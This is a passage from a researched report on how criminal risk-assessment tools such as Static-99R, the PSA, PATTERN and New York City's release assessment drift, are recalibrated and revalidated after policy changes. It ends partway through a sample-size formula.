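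Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, reports that the year of release did not meaningfully explain why recidivism rates differed between samples, but she lists falling crime and reoffending among the reasons current estimates may be too high. The routine samples have a five-year rate of about 7%, while a newer study of more than 17,000 men in Texas found 4%. The evidence suggests that rates have fallen since the 1970s, but nobody has separated the effect of time from those of place and selection.

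Changes in reporting could also shift the norms. Helmus notes that victims in Canada reported more sexual offences from 2017, after the #MeToo movement began, which could raise the recorded reoffending rate for each score.

### The choice of comparison group

An evaluator also has to choose which table to use, and that choice can matter more than the table's age. At a score of 2, the 2021 routine norms give 4.6% and the high-risk norms give 11.3%. The gap is 0.97 in log-odds, which is almost five times the change from 2016 to 2021 and equivalent to more than two and a half points on the score.

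The gap closes as scores rise. At a score of 6 the rates are 17.6% and 25.7%, and at a score of 10 they are 48.7% and 48.4%. Hanson, Thornton and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?*, which covered 21 studies with 8,805 men. Its routine and high-risk groups differed consistently only at low and moderate scores.

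The developers recommend the routine norms unless there is a strong reason to use the others. According to Abbott and Franklin, the developers also allow local norms if the local sample includes at least 100 men who reoffended. About 7% of men in the routine samples reoffended within five years. At that rate, a state would need to follow roughly 1,500 men for five years to find 100 who reoffended, so local norms have the same built-in delay as the Chicago models.

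For the current workbook, Helmus and colleagues replaced the five-year routine norms in 2021 and added ten-year ones, but they left the high-risk norms, the percentiles and the risk ratios as they were in 2016. An evaluator who moves a man from the routine table to the high-risk table is therefore also switching to older data. If reoffending has fallen in both groups, part of the gap between 4.6% and 11.3% arises because the high-risk table is older.

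Keeping the old risk ratios seems to do less harm. They compare the risk at each score with the risk at a score of 2, and they come from data on men released between 1976 and 2005. The old ratio for a score of 6 is 3.77. The ratio in the newer routine norms is almost the same, at 3.83, because the risk is 17.6% at a score of 6 and 4.6% at a score of 2.

The percentiles show where a score ranks among Canadian men convicted of sexual offences, based on releases between 1990 and 2005. They could be wrong today even if every predicted rate were right, because courts may now be convicting a different mix of men.

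### How risk falls while the score stays the same

Static-99R estimates a man's risk on the day of his release. If he then lives in the community for ten years without a new sexual offence, his risk falls, but rescoring him gives the same score because the items concern his past, and even the age item uses his age at release. Rescoring therefore doesn't help here the way it does with the pretrial tool described earlier.

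A 2018 study by Hanson and others measured this fall in risk among 7,225 men from 20 samples. Helmus reports the results. Within five years of release, 9% had been caught for a new sexual offence. The total rose to 13% after ten years, 16% after fifteen, 18% after twenty and 18.5% after twenty-five. Of the 91% with no new sexual offence in the first five years, 4.4% were caught in the next five. Of the men who still had none after twenty years, only 0.6% were caught in the next five.

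The study used a form of survival analysis. The researchers divided the time after release into short periods, which gave 105,347 observations. For each period, they checked whether a man who had not yet been caught for a new sexual offence was caught then. The chance of this is called the hazard. They found that its log-odds fell by a constant amount each year:

log(*h*ₜ / (1 − *h*ₜ)) = *a* − *b* × *t*

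Here *h*ₜ is the hazard in year *t*, *a* depends on the man's risk at release, and *b* is the yearly fall. The chance of being caught at least once in *n* years is then:

1 − (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

In 2021, Thornton and others published a method that uses these relationships. An evaluator starts with the five-year rate for a man's score, finds the value of *a* that would produce it, and calculates the hazard for each later year. Helmus and colleagues used the method to add 20-year projections to the routine norms. Very few men are caught for a first new sexual offence after 20 years, so these projections are close to lifetime rates.

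| Score at release | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 25.0% | 31.2% |

The table also allows a rough estimate of the remaining risk. Of 100 men released with a score of 6, about 25 are caught within ten years and 31.2 within twenty. So of the 75 men still offence-free after ten years, 6.2, or 8.3%, are caught in the next ten. That is slightly less than the 8.9% for a newly released man with a score of 2. For a man with a score of 2 who has gone ten years without a sexual offence, the same calculation gives 1.8%.

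An individual result therefore goes out of date much faster than the norms. For a man with a score of 6, using the 2016 norms in 2021 would have overstated the five-year risk by a factor of about 1.2. Ignoring five offence-free years would overstate his remaining risk by a factor of 1.9, because it has dropped from 31.2% to 16.5%. Ignoring ten offence-free years would overstate it by a factor of 3.8.

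The fall could happen even if no individual man became safer. Men with the same score differ in ways that the tool doesn't measure, and the riskiest tend to be caught early, which leaves a group with a lower average risk. Either way, a man who has reached ten years without an offence belongs to a lower-risk group, so the reason for the fall doesn't affect the prediction.

According to Helmus and colleagues, a new conviction for a non-sexual offence returns a man's risk to what it was 3.3 years earlier. Someone convicted of theft after ten years without a sexual offence has the same risk as someone who has gone 6.7 years without one. Evaluators apply the setback only once, however many such convictions there are, and they don't count time in custody as offence-free.

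Hanson drew on this research as a paid expert in a legal challenge to Michigan's sex offender registry. He told the court that after ten years without a sexual offence, most men with a sexual conviction are no more likely to commit another than men in general are to commit a first. After twenty years, he said, this is true of all of them. He put the lifetime rate for men in general at just under 2%, in line with the 1.8% above. A score of 2 is close to the median, so the calculation supports his claim about most men. Men with a score of 6 are still well above the general rate after ten years.

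### Reassessing factors that can change

Offence-free time is an indirect sign that someone's life has changed. Static-99 contains no changeable factors, so Hanson and Thornton warned from the start that it could not measure change or show whether treatment had worked. Evaluators who want to measure change directly use a separate scale, such as STABLE-2007. Helmus reports that combining STABLE-2007 with Static-99R predicts reoffending better than either does alone, although adding further scales tends to improve prediction only slightly.

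Changeable factors may also explain why the same score carries different risks in different samples. According to Helmus, Hanson and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation. Two groups can have the same criminal records and the same average score, but the group whose members have more current problems will reoffend more. If they are right, some of the apparent ageing of the norms comes from changes in factors the tool never measured. An agency that measured those factors regularly could notice the change before the new offences appeared in its records.

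Even when evaluators know that the norms are out of date, correcting them by judgement alone is risky. Helmus describes a study of 441 men released from Minnesota prisons in 2012, in which a scoring tool's risk levels were strongly related to new sexual arrests. A committee that included a prison warden, a police officer and a treatment specialist set its own levels using the tool's results and whatever else it considered relevant, and those levels had little or no relationship to new arrests.

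### Old norms in court

Changes in the norms matter most in civil commitment cases. By 2015, 20 US states and the District of Columbia had laws allowing civil commitment. Many of these laws imply a risk threshold. In Washington State, the test is whether a man is more likely than not to reoffend, which means a probability above 50%. Helmus finds it ironic that such a severe restriction of liberty depends on absolute rates, the least reliable information these tools provide.

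Under the 1999 norms, a man with a score of 6 had a 51% chance of a new sexual conviction within 15 years, just over the 50% threshold. About 12% of the original sample scored 6 or higher. Under the 2021 routine norms, a man needs a score of 8 to pass 50%, even over 20 years, and only about 1.5% of men score 8 or higher. The samples and periods differ, but the old norms clearly placed many more men above the threshold.

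Abbott and Franklin argue that the tool has been too unstable for such decisions. The developers withdrew a 2009 edition of the workbook after two months because its tables contained errors. They offered evaluators four comparison groups in 2009, three in 2012 and two in 2015. In 2012 a Wisconsin court excluded the tool from a case because the developers had repeatedly refused to share their data with other researchers.

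Other researchers objected to the loss of old data. In 2015 the developers dropped a large sample from a state hospital in Bridgewater, Massachusetts, whose members were released between 1957 and 1986. This and some other changes shrank the high-risk group by 35%, to 860 men, and made its rates less precise. *The 2015 Static-99R* therefore offered alternative tables based on the full high-risk data from 2009. Those tables have narrower margins of error but describe men released much longer ago. With so few high-risk samples, the developers could not have both recent data and precise rates.

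The developers respond to complaints about changing norms by saying that regular updates keep each change small. In passages that Palo Alto University quotes, Lee and Hanson argue that courts can adapt more easily to small changes than to a large one after many years. They also think the 2021 update is unlikely to alter decisions about whether someone passes a threshold, because risk factors outside the tool matter more.

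A rough test of this claim is whether the update changed which scores carry a projected 20-year risk above 50%. Under the 2021 norms, a man with a score of 7 has a risk of 40.2%, and adding back the 0.2 in log-odds that the update removed raises it only to about 45%. A man with a score of 8 has a risk of 50.3%, just above the line, and his risk was higher before the update. The small update therefore left the lowest score above 50% at 8, whereas the whole change since 1999 moved it from 6 to 8.

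This supports updating often, but it doesn't help anyone a court detained using the first norms. Abbott and Franklin write that nobody knows how many men are in that position.

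## What happens when the policy around a tool changes

Drift can be gradual, like the differences that built up over years between Chicago's birth cohorts, or abrupt, as it can be when a new bail policy takes effect. If the policy changes how often released defendants miss court or get arrested, a pretrial tool's predicted rates can be badly wrong almost at once, even if somebody checked them the month before.

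### The argument about zombie predictions

Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* (2018) that developers build pretrial tools from records of people released under older bail practices, and that reforms such as court reminders and release without cash bail then make people less likely to miss court or get arrested. Because the tools don't account for this change, they overstate risk from the day the reforms begin. Koepke and Robinson call these errors "zombie predictions", because old data come back to life in a system that has since changed.

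The data behind these tools are old. Virginia's developers built their tool from cases in 1998 and 1999 and later revised it with cases from 2005. Colorado released its tool in October 2012, seven months before it enacted a sweeping bail reform. New York City's pretrial agency planned a new tool based on cases from 2009 to 2015, but the city didn't offer supervised release citywide until 2016. Giving recent cases more weight, as Montana and colleagues suggest, wouldn't have helped there, because even the latest cases predated the citywide programme.

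Court reminders seem to work. In a New York City experiment that Koepke and Robinson cite, text messages cut missed court dates by 21%, and messages with more information cut them by 26%. In Jefferson County, Colorado, 92% of the people a caller reached by phone came to court, compared with 73% of those the caller couldn't reach. The calls probably explain only part of that gap, since people who answer the phone may lead more settled lives.

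The evidence on cash bail is weaker. Koepke and Robinson rely on a study of Harris County, Texas, which estimated that releasing 40,000 more people whose bail was set at the lowest amount would have prevented about 1,600 felonies and 2,400 misdemeanours. But some of those crimes would have happened after the person's case ended, which is outside the period a pretrial tool covers. They also cite a study of Kentucky, where missed court dates and pretrial crime rose slightly after the state brought in a risk tool and other reforms, so a tool trained on earlier Kentucky cases would have understated risk.

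Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, tried both reforms together. In September 2017 its chief judge told judges to avoid cash bail where possible, and the Circuit Court of Cook County's *General Order No. 18.8A* also required reminders by phone or text from that December. Stemen and Olson's *Dollars and Sense in Cook County* compared defendants from before and after the order, following each for up to a year and adjusting for differences in their cases. The share with a new criminal charge hardly changed, at 17.5% before and 17.1% after, while the share who missed court rose from 16.7% to 19.8%. The reminders may still have helped, because even more people might have missed court without them. But a tool trained on the county's earlier cases would have predicted too few missed court dates, whereas a zombie prediction overstates risk.

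Koepke and Robinson's main evidence that tools overstate risk comes from Colorado. The state's tool sorts defendants into four categories, and its developers published the rates they expected in each.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court, predicted | 5% | 15% | 23% | 49% |
| Denver, 2014 | 5% | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Mesa County, 2014 | 7% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
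| New offence, predicted | 9% | 20% | 31% | 42% |
| Denver, 2014 | 4% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Mesa County, 2014 | 11% | 21% | 25% | 28% |

The predictions for category 4 were much too high in both places, but the timing doesn't suggest that the reform was the cause. Colorado enacted its law in May 2013, so if it had lowered the rates, we would expect them to be lower in 2014 than in 2013. In Denver's category 4, they rose slightly, from 20% to 23% for missed court dates and from 18% to 20% for new offences. Denver was also unusual before the law passed. In 2012, it placed 49% of its defendants in the top two categories, while the developers had expected 31%.

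Some of the gap may come from fitting the tool to a limited number of cases. A tool built this way reflects some chance patterns along with the real ones, which exaggerates the differences between risk categories. New cases don't repeat the chance patterns, so people in the highest-risk category tend to do better than predicted even if no policy has changed.

### The violence flag in Cook County

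The PSA flags some defendants as at high risk of a new violent offence. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* reports that just under 1% of flagged people whom Cook County released between October 2017 and December 2018 were charged with a new violent offence before their cases ended. It describes this as more than ten times lower than the rate in the PSA's training documents, but it gives that rate as 7%, which makes the ratio closer to seven. The Champion's *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, an article for defence lawyers, puts the training rate between 8.6% and 11%, which fits "ten times" better.

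The county's rate was already low before the reform, so the 2017 order is very unlikely to have caused the gap, even though the case looks like a zombie prediction. Austin and Naro-Ware (2020), in *Why Bail Reform is Safe and Effective*, give the court's figures for all released defendants. In the 15 months before the order, 0.7% faced a new violent charge, compared with 0.6% in the 15 months after it. Stemen and Olson also found almost no change, with 3.0% before and 3.1% after. Drift between the years of the training data and 2016 remains possible.

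The court's 0.6% is lower than Stemen and Olson's 3.1% mainly because the court defined violence more narrowly. According to the magazine Reason, the court counted crimes such as murder, rape, robbery and aggravated battery but left out domestic violence and assault with a deadly weapon. The ABA Journal's *Number of crimes committed by released arrestees jumped after Chicago-area bail reform* reports that the court also counted only the first new charge against each person, so it would have missed a robbery that followed a drug charge. When the Chicago Tribune included domestic violence, battery and simple assault, the rate for the same defendants rose from 0.6% to 2.4%. Stemen and Olson used a similarly broad definition that included misdemeanours.

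The court also followed people for too short a time after the order, an average of 154 days compared with 243 before it. In *Does Bail Reform Increase Crime?* (2020), Cassell and Fowles estimated that a comparable follow-up would have raised the number of people charged with any new crime after the order by 29%, from 4,164 to 5,376. They concluded that the reform had led to substantially more crime by released defendants. Stemen and Olson had records for individual defendants, so they didn't need to estimate the missing months, and they found no increase in the rate.

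By a rough calculation, these two choices could explain much of the tenfold gap. If they affected flagged people in the same proportion as everyone else, the wider definition would multiply the 1% by 2.4 / 0.6 = 4 and the longer follow-up would multiply it by 1.29, giving about 5%. The training rate of 7% to 11% would then be only 1.4 to 2.1 times as high. This assumes that the PSA's developers counted assaults and domestic violence as violent. If they used a list as narrow as the court's, much more of the gap would remain.

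Local differences could account for the rest. The Appeal reports that 3% of flagged people in Kentucky were arrested for new violence, compared with 14% of people in New Jersey's highest risk category. A New Jersey court official suggested that release rates might explain part of the difference, since New Jersey released 96% of defendants and Kentucky released 69%. But Cook County released 84%, more than Kentucky, and had a lower rate of new violence.

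The PSA probably did overstate the risk of new arrests in general. In the training data, police rearrested 55% of people with the highest score for new criminal activity. In Cook County, 24% of people with that score faced a new charge, or about 31% after the same correction for follow-up. This comparison doesn't depend on how violence is defined, but some arrests never lead to a charge, which would lower the county's figure.

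Different definitions can also make outcomes appear to improve over time. CBS News reported that about 1% of people released in the first two years after cash bail ended faced a new violent charge, and described this as lower than Stemen and Olson's 3%. But CBS lists only serious violent crimes, such as robbery and aggravated battery, while the 3% includes misdemeanour battery. Comparing the two figures therefore probably can't show whether violence fell.

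### When help makes a correct prediction look wrong

Suppose a tool predicts that 40 of 100 high-risk defendants will miss court, and 40 would if they got no help. The court sends them all reminders and offers them lifts, and only 20 miss court. The tool now looks badly calibrated, even though it was right about what would have happened without the help. To check this, the court would have to withhold help from some defendants chosen at random and see how many miss court.

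Renorming could undo the success. Suppose the court helps only groups with a predicted rate above 30%. The new table predicts 20% for this group, so the court withdraws the help and the rate returns to 40%. After the next renorming, the court restores the help and the cycle repeats.

Perdomo and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), studied predictions that alter the outcomes they predict. They write *θ* for a model's settings, such as its weights, and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on the model's predictions. The model's error on a case *z* is ℓ(*z*; *θ*). A model *θ*\* is at a stable point if:

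*θ*\* = the *θ* that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over cases from *D*(*θ*\*)

A model is at a stable point when it is the best possible fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. The court above has no stable point, because any prediction over 30% leads to a rate of 20%, and any lower prediction leads to one of 40%.

A court that responds less abruptly to predictions can reach a point where the predicted and actual rates match. Suppose it gives more help the higher the predicted rate, so that the actual rate is 40% minus half the prediction. A prediction of 40% then leads to an actual rate of 20%. Renorming the tool to predict 20% leads to an actual rate of 30%, and further rounds give 25%, 27.5% and so on, approaching 26.7%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges like this if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes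 in the model and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions.

A stable point isn't necessarily a good outcome. At 26.7% the predictions are perfectly calibrated, but more people miss court than when the court acted on the "wrong" prediction of 40%. (Developers who train AI models against a known test also change the behaviour that the test measures.)

An inflated risk score can also help cause the missed court dates it predicts. Koepke and Robinson imagine a busy single mother who needs only a phone reminder. Because her score is inflated, she gets a curfew and monthly visits to a pretrial office, which she struggles to manage, and she misses some of her court dates. They cite studies in which low-risk defendants did worse under such conditions. In a case like hers, the inflated score would look accurate when compared with outcomes, so the comparison could miss the error in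 a zombie prediction.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. In New Jersey in 2017, 7.5% of defendants left jail without conditions, although planners had expected 26.9%. Koepke and Robinson can't say whether inflated scores, more serious charges or cautious judges caused the gap. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that governments often introduce risk tools alongside other reforms, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate.

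### Outcomes seen only for people who go free

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come to court if released. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from. The problem affects both the data used to build a tool and the data used to check it.

The Cook County figure of 1% covers only flagged people who got out. According to The Appeal, more than half of the county's high-risk defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, and judges presumably tried to hold the most dangerous. If half of the flagged people stayed in jail, their rate if released would have to be 13% for the rate among all flagged people to equal the 7% in the training data, which is high but possible.

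The order also changed which defendants were released. According to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Chief Judge Evans releases bail reform report*, judges refused bail in 2,192 felony cases in the 15 months after the order, up from 267 in the 15 months before. In murder cases, the refusal rate rose from 46.5% to 92.3%. Stemen and Olson adjusted for charges and PSA scores, but they couldn't adjust for everything a judge noticed in the courtroom.

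Selective labels make a tool overpredict only if detained people were safer than released people with the same score. That could happen under cash bail, which keeps poor people in jail whether or not they are dangerous. If judges detain people because of warning signs that the tool doesn't record, the tool will tend to underpredict. The Champion argues that selective labels make tools overpredict, because the records leave out detained people who would have done well, but the records also leave out those who would have done badly.

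For example, suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 people with the same score, and 18 of the 60 (30%) miss court. The other 40 are riskier, and 20 of them would have missed court if released. A tool trained on the released people predicts 30% for everyone with that score. If a reform then releases all 100, 38 miss court, so the tool understates the risk from the first day even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

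The extra releases can't be the main reason missed court dates rose in Cook County. Stemen and Olson estimate that the order led to about 500 extra releases out of 9,200. If everyone else had kept missing court at the old rate, about 74% of those 500 people would have had to miss court to produce the increase. Removing the bail money that people stood to lose may have mattered more.

### When a ranking is enough

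After a reform, a tool may still rank people correctly by risk even if its predicted rates are no longer accurate. In Denver, the predicted and actual rates of new offences differ by 0.86, 1.20, 1.02 and 1.06 in log-odds across the four categories. These gaps are similar in size, as were those between the two sets of Static-99R norms, so the Denver tool still separated riskier people from safer ones about as well as its developers expected.

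The ranking of people by their risk of missing court in Mesa County held up less well. The developers expected people in category 4 to miss court almost ten times as often as people in category 1, but they did so only about twice as often. The order was still right. A reform can shrink the differences between categories in this way if it gives most of its help to high-risk people, or if the help works better for them. Reminders, for instance, help people who forget their court dates but have little effect on people who intend to flee.

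A ranking is enough when a court has a fixed amount of help to give and wants to give it to the people most at risk. A pretrial office with time to phone 200 people a month can call the 200 with the highest scores, whether their chance of missing court is 40% or 20%. Even then, the people at highest risk may not be the ones a call would help most.

Detention is different, because the judge has to decide whether the risk is high enough to justify jail. Flagged people in Cook County had about twice the rate of new violent charges of unflagged people, 1% compared with 0.5%. But detaining 100 flagged people would have prevented only about one of them from facing such a charge on the court's definition, or perhaps five on the wider definition. The law professor Sandra Mayson, whom The Appeal interviewed, argues that courts should detain a defendant only if the same risk would justify detaining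 someone not accused of any crime. A judge can't apply that standard without knowing the actual rate.

There is some doubt about whether the flag ranks people correctly by risk of violence. Stemen and Olson found no link between the flag and new violence after adjusting for other factors, such as whether the current charge was for an offence against a person. But the flag is partly based on whether the current charge is violent, so the adjustment removes part of what the flag measures. The PSA's separate score for new criminal activity was little help in predicting violence. In *Protecting Pretrial Freedom* (2019), the campaign group Coalition to End Money Bond reported that 20 of the 2,874 released people with the highest score (0.7%) were arrested for a new violent offence, compared with 0.5% of people with lower scores.

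After an abrupt change, a court may have to rely on the old ranking for some time. Stemen and Olson's post-reform group had their first hearings between November 2017 and April 2018, so following them all for a full year took until April 2019, 19 months after the order. A court can get an earlier warning by comparing how many people released before and after a reform face new charges in their first three months. Cassell and Fowles estimate that a little over a quarter of the new charges Cook County defendants face within 15 months come in the first three months. Those early charges are too few to set new norms for a full year, but they may be enough to show that the old norms no longer fit.

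## How often risk tools are revalidated, and what a revalidation can detect

The only way to know that a tool's norms are out of date is to compare them with new outcomes. American law now requires this comparison at set intervals for some tools, and the intervals differ widely.

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the U.S. Justice Department to review and validate its risk assessment system for federal prisoners "on an annual basis". California's *SB 36* (2019) requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least once every three years, using the most recent data from their own area or, if they have none, data from a similar place in California. An earlier draft of the bill required validation every six months. New York State's bail reform, in force since January 2020, requires tools to be "empirically validated and regularly revalidated" but sets no interval.

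The table compares rules with practice for the federal prison tool, named PATTERN, and for New York City's pretrial tool.

| What has to be redone | Required interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of PATTERN | One year | Gaps of 11, 15 and 17 months between reports, then no new report for at least 17 months |
| A federal prisoner's own PATTERN score | 180 days, or 90 days in the last year before release (prison service policy) | Staff did 70% to 79% of first reassessments on time |
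| Validation of New York City's pretrial tool | "Regularly", since 2020 | The city replaced its 2003 tool after 16 years |

The figures on reassessments come from *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), and cover assessments of prisoners' needs as well as their risk. Prison staff mostly blamed technology for the delays, because the system sometimes recorded nothing when they pressed the button to rescore a prisoner. GAO describes the validations of PATTERN as annual, but dates the latest one to August 2024, 17 months before its own audit.

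New York began replacing its old tool in November 2019, slightly before the 2020 date that Montana and colleagues give.

### The steps of a revalidation

To revalidate a tool, a researcher first chooses people whose records the developers did not use, often everyone released in a recent year, though some always have to be left out. For the latest review of PATTERN, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the consultants Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque began with 42,717 people released in the year to September 2019. They dropped 2,424 whose records lacked the classification form that PATTERN's items come from. Most of those had entered prison before September 2006, so the review provides little evidence about people who served the longest sentences.

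The researcher then follows everyone for the same period the norms cover. Of the men in that review, 28.5% reoffended within one year and 46.8% within three. Anyone who compared a one-year result with three-year norms would wrongly conclude that the norms were much too high.

Once the outcomes are known, the researcher can calculate the AUC, the ratio of expected to observed events, and the calibration slope. Suppose a tool's norms give rates of 5%, 10% and 20% for its low, medium and high groups, and a researcher follows 2,000 people. The last two columns show two possible results.

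| | People | Events expected | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Medium | 800 | 80 | 64 | 72 |
| High | 400 | 80 | 64 | 48 |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| AUC | | 0.656 | 0.652 | 0.598 |
| Calibration slope | | 1 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

In both results the ratio of expected to observed events is 200 / 160 = 1.25. The slope tells them apart. It is the *b* in this equation, where *q* is the predicted rate and *p* the actual one:

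log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*q* / (1 − *q*))

If *b* is 1, the groups differ by as much as the norms imply. If it is below 1, the norms exaggerate the differences. The Chicago researchers used a simpler slope, which multiplies the predicted probability itself, so the two slopes are not interchangeable.

In result A, the slope is close to 1, and the simplest repair works. The researcher shifts the intercept by subtracting 0.25 from the log-odds in every group. This gives predicted rates of 3.9%, 8.0% and 16.3%, close to the actual rates of 4%, 8% and 16%.

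In result B, the same shift gives the correct total but the wrong rate for every group. It predicts 3.9%, 8.0% and 16.3%, but the actual rates are 5%, 9% and 12%. Replacing the table with one that uses the actual rates would fix the calibration but would not improve the AUC, which has dropped to 0.598. Improving the AUC would require refitting the tool by estimating the weights again, or rebuilding it with different items if the old ones no longer carry enough information.

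Each repair needs more data than the one before. Correcting the intercept means estimating one number, while refitting a ten-item tool means estimating at least ten. Even telling result A from result B is hard with 2,000 people. If the high group's true rate were 16%, 95% of samples would have between about 50 and 78 events by chance, and result B's 48 is just outside that range. A sample big enough to show that the norms are wrong may be too small to show how to correct them.

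The researcher should also repeat the checks within subgroups, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, as they do in PATTERN.

### Four reviews of the federal prison tool

PATTERN uses 15 items to predict whether a federal prisoner will be rearrested or returned to federal prison within three years of release. It has separate scales for men and women, with one scale for any new offence and another for violent offences. Prisoners at the two lowest of its four risk levels can earn 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days, instead of 10. Its developers used records of 222,970 people released between the 2009 and 2015 fiscal years, and prisons began using the tool in January 2020.

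The first review, the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), found mistakes. It reported that the published scoring sheet gave up to 20 points for criminal history on the women's violence scale, while the developers' analysis had given up to 10. The developers had also used age at release, whereas prison staff score age at the time of the assessment, and had counted each day of work in the prison factories as a separate completed programme.

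When the consultants corrected the data and re-estimated the weights, 37 of the 60 weights changed. About a tenth of prisoners moved to a different risk level, and 5,130 men crossed the eligibility cutoff for the extra credit. The institute postponed the revalidation until it had a corrected tool.

The tool had been in use for only a year, so none of this was drift. The developers' tests could not have caught the errors on the scoring sheet, because the developers scored people with the right weights while the prisons used the wrong ones. A yearly review is therefore useful even for a tool too new to have drifted.

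The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* introduced the corrected version, 1.3, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.79. The prisons adopted it in spring 2022. In the 2024 report, which covers people released in the 2019 fiscal year, the AUCs for three-year outcomes are 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women for any new offence, and 0.770 and 0.745 for violence. The original version's corresponding AUCs were slightly higher, at 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77, for people released in 2014 and 2015. The weights and the definitions of several items changed in between, so the drop should not be attributed to the tool's age.

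The reviews give better evidence that individual assessments go stale. Hester and Labrecque scored each man at his first assessment in prison and again at his last before release. The AUC for any new offence was 0.739 with the first score and 0.775 with the last. Of the men whose risk level fell between the two assessments, 35.5% reoffended, compared with 47.4% of those whose level stayed the same and 64.8% of those whose level rose. Growing older accounted for about a third of the average drop in scores, and the rest came from other items, such as completed programmes and time without a disciplinary report.

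### Errors that differ by group

The reviews have repeatedly found that the same score corresponds to different reoffending rates for different racial and ethnic groups. The next table shows the share of men at each risk level who reoffended within three years, calculated from the counts in the 2024 report.

| Risk level | All men | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
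| Minimum | 9.6% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| Low | 31.4% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 56.0% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 63.1% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 77.9% |
| High | 77.5% | 80.4% | 75.6% | 75.7% | 87.4% |

Native American men at the low level reoffended almost as often as men in general at the medium level. (Their figure for the minimum level means little, because only 34 men were in it.)

Among men with the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to reoffend, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. But among men with the same score on the violence scale, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men to be arrested for violence. Lowering Black men's scores on both scales would therefore correct the error on the first scale but worsen the error on the violence scale.

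It is less clear whether these gaps are growing. According to the National Institute of Justice, overprediction for Black women rose from 6.9 points among people released in 2018 to 7.9 among those released in 2019, and overprediction for Black men also increased. For Hispanic men it shrank from about 6 points to 4.3. The 2019 group included only 1,237 Black women, and the margin of error on their reoffending rate alone is about 2.5 points either way, so a one-point change could easily be chance. Several small changes in the same direction would be harder to attribute to chance.

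The consultants found significant overprediction for Black women in the data the developers used to build the tool, so the gaps certainly did not begin as drift. The consultants add that changes in each group's arrest rates may have influenced the results since then.

The Justice Department's main response so far came in 2022, when it moved the cut-off points between risk levels. This reduced the differences between groups in how many people land in the higher levels, but the gaps between people with the same score remained, because moving a cut-off doesn't change what a score means. The department is also exploring whether it could train the tool on new convictions instead of arrests, and in 2023 a statistician joined the team to look for other methods. Researchers have proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool can't satisfy every common definition of fairness at once.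 But the law requires the department to reduce such disparities as far as possible, and three revalidations in a row have found the same problem. Revalidating a tool on a fixed schedule therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct the errors it finds.

### Sixteen years with one pretrial tool

New York City's 2003 tool had six items. Four were about a defendant's ties to the community, such as having a working phone, and the other two were about past warrants and open cases. The agency that ran the tool published an evaluation of it in 2007 but kept using the tool for another twelve years.

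Before replacing New York City's old release assessment, Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York tested it on about 70,000 cases from 2014 (*Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment*, 2020). The AUC was 0.670. Among released defendants, 6.4% of those the tool had recommended for release without conditions missed court, compared with 11.1% of the moderate-risk group and 20.0% of those it had not recommended. So after eleven years, the tool still ranked the three groups in the right order. The 2014 AUC alone can't show how much accuracy the tool had lost, because that requires the same measurement from 2003.

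The tool's recommendations were worse than its ranking of defendants by risk. It advised against unconditional release for 46.4% of defendants, yet four in five of those whom judges released came to all their hearings. Judges released 65.4% of all defendants without conditions at the first hearing, nearly twice the 34.8% the tool recommended. The cut-offs may have been too strict from the start, or may have become too strict as the city changed, but the AUC would not have revealed the mismatch in either case.

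The researchers chose to rebuild the tool. The new version has eight items, six of them about criminal history, and gives judges an estimated rate of appearance along with the recommendation. Peterson (2020) reports in *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* that it recommended 85% of defendants for unconditional release in its first four months.

Peterson also checked the new tool early on. The share of people who had come to court so far fell at every step down the scale, from 97.7% at the best score to 36.1% at the worst. But only about 40% of the cases had finished when the pandemic closed the courts, and people with open cases could still miss a hearing. The results were therefore good evidence about the ranking but weak evidence about the rates. Peterson wrote that a full validation would follow once enough cases had closed.

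The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) still describes a tool with eight factors based on the same 1.6 million cases. The newest arrests used to build the model date from 2013, so they are 13 years old. The Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) studied how often judges followed the tool's recommendations between 2021 and 2023, but judges can follow a tool even after its norms have gone out of date.

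### How many events a revalidation needs

Random variation limits what any revalidation can detect. Suppose the norms predict a rate of 10% and the true rate has dropped by a fifth, to 8%. In a sample of 100 people, the expected number of events would fall from 10 to 8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the number of events, because the logarithm of a count has a standard error of about 1 divided by the square root of the count. If *r* is the ratio of the true rate to the predicted rate, this gives:

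events needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) / log(*r*))²

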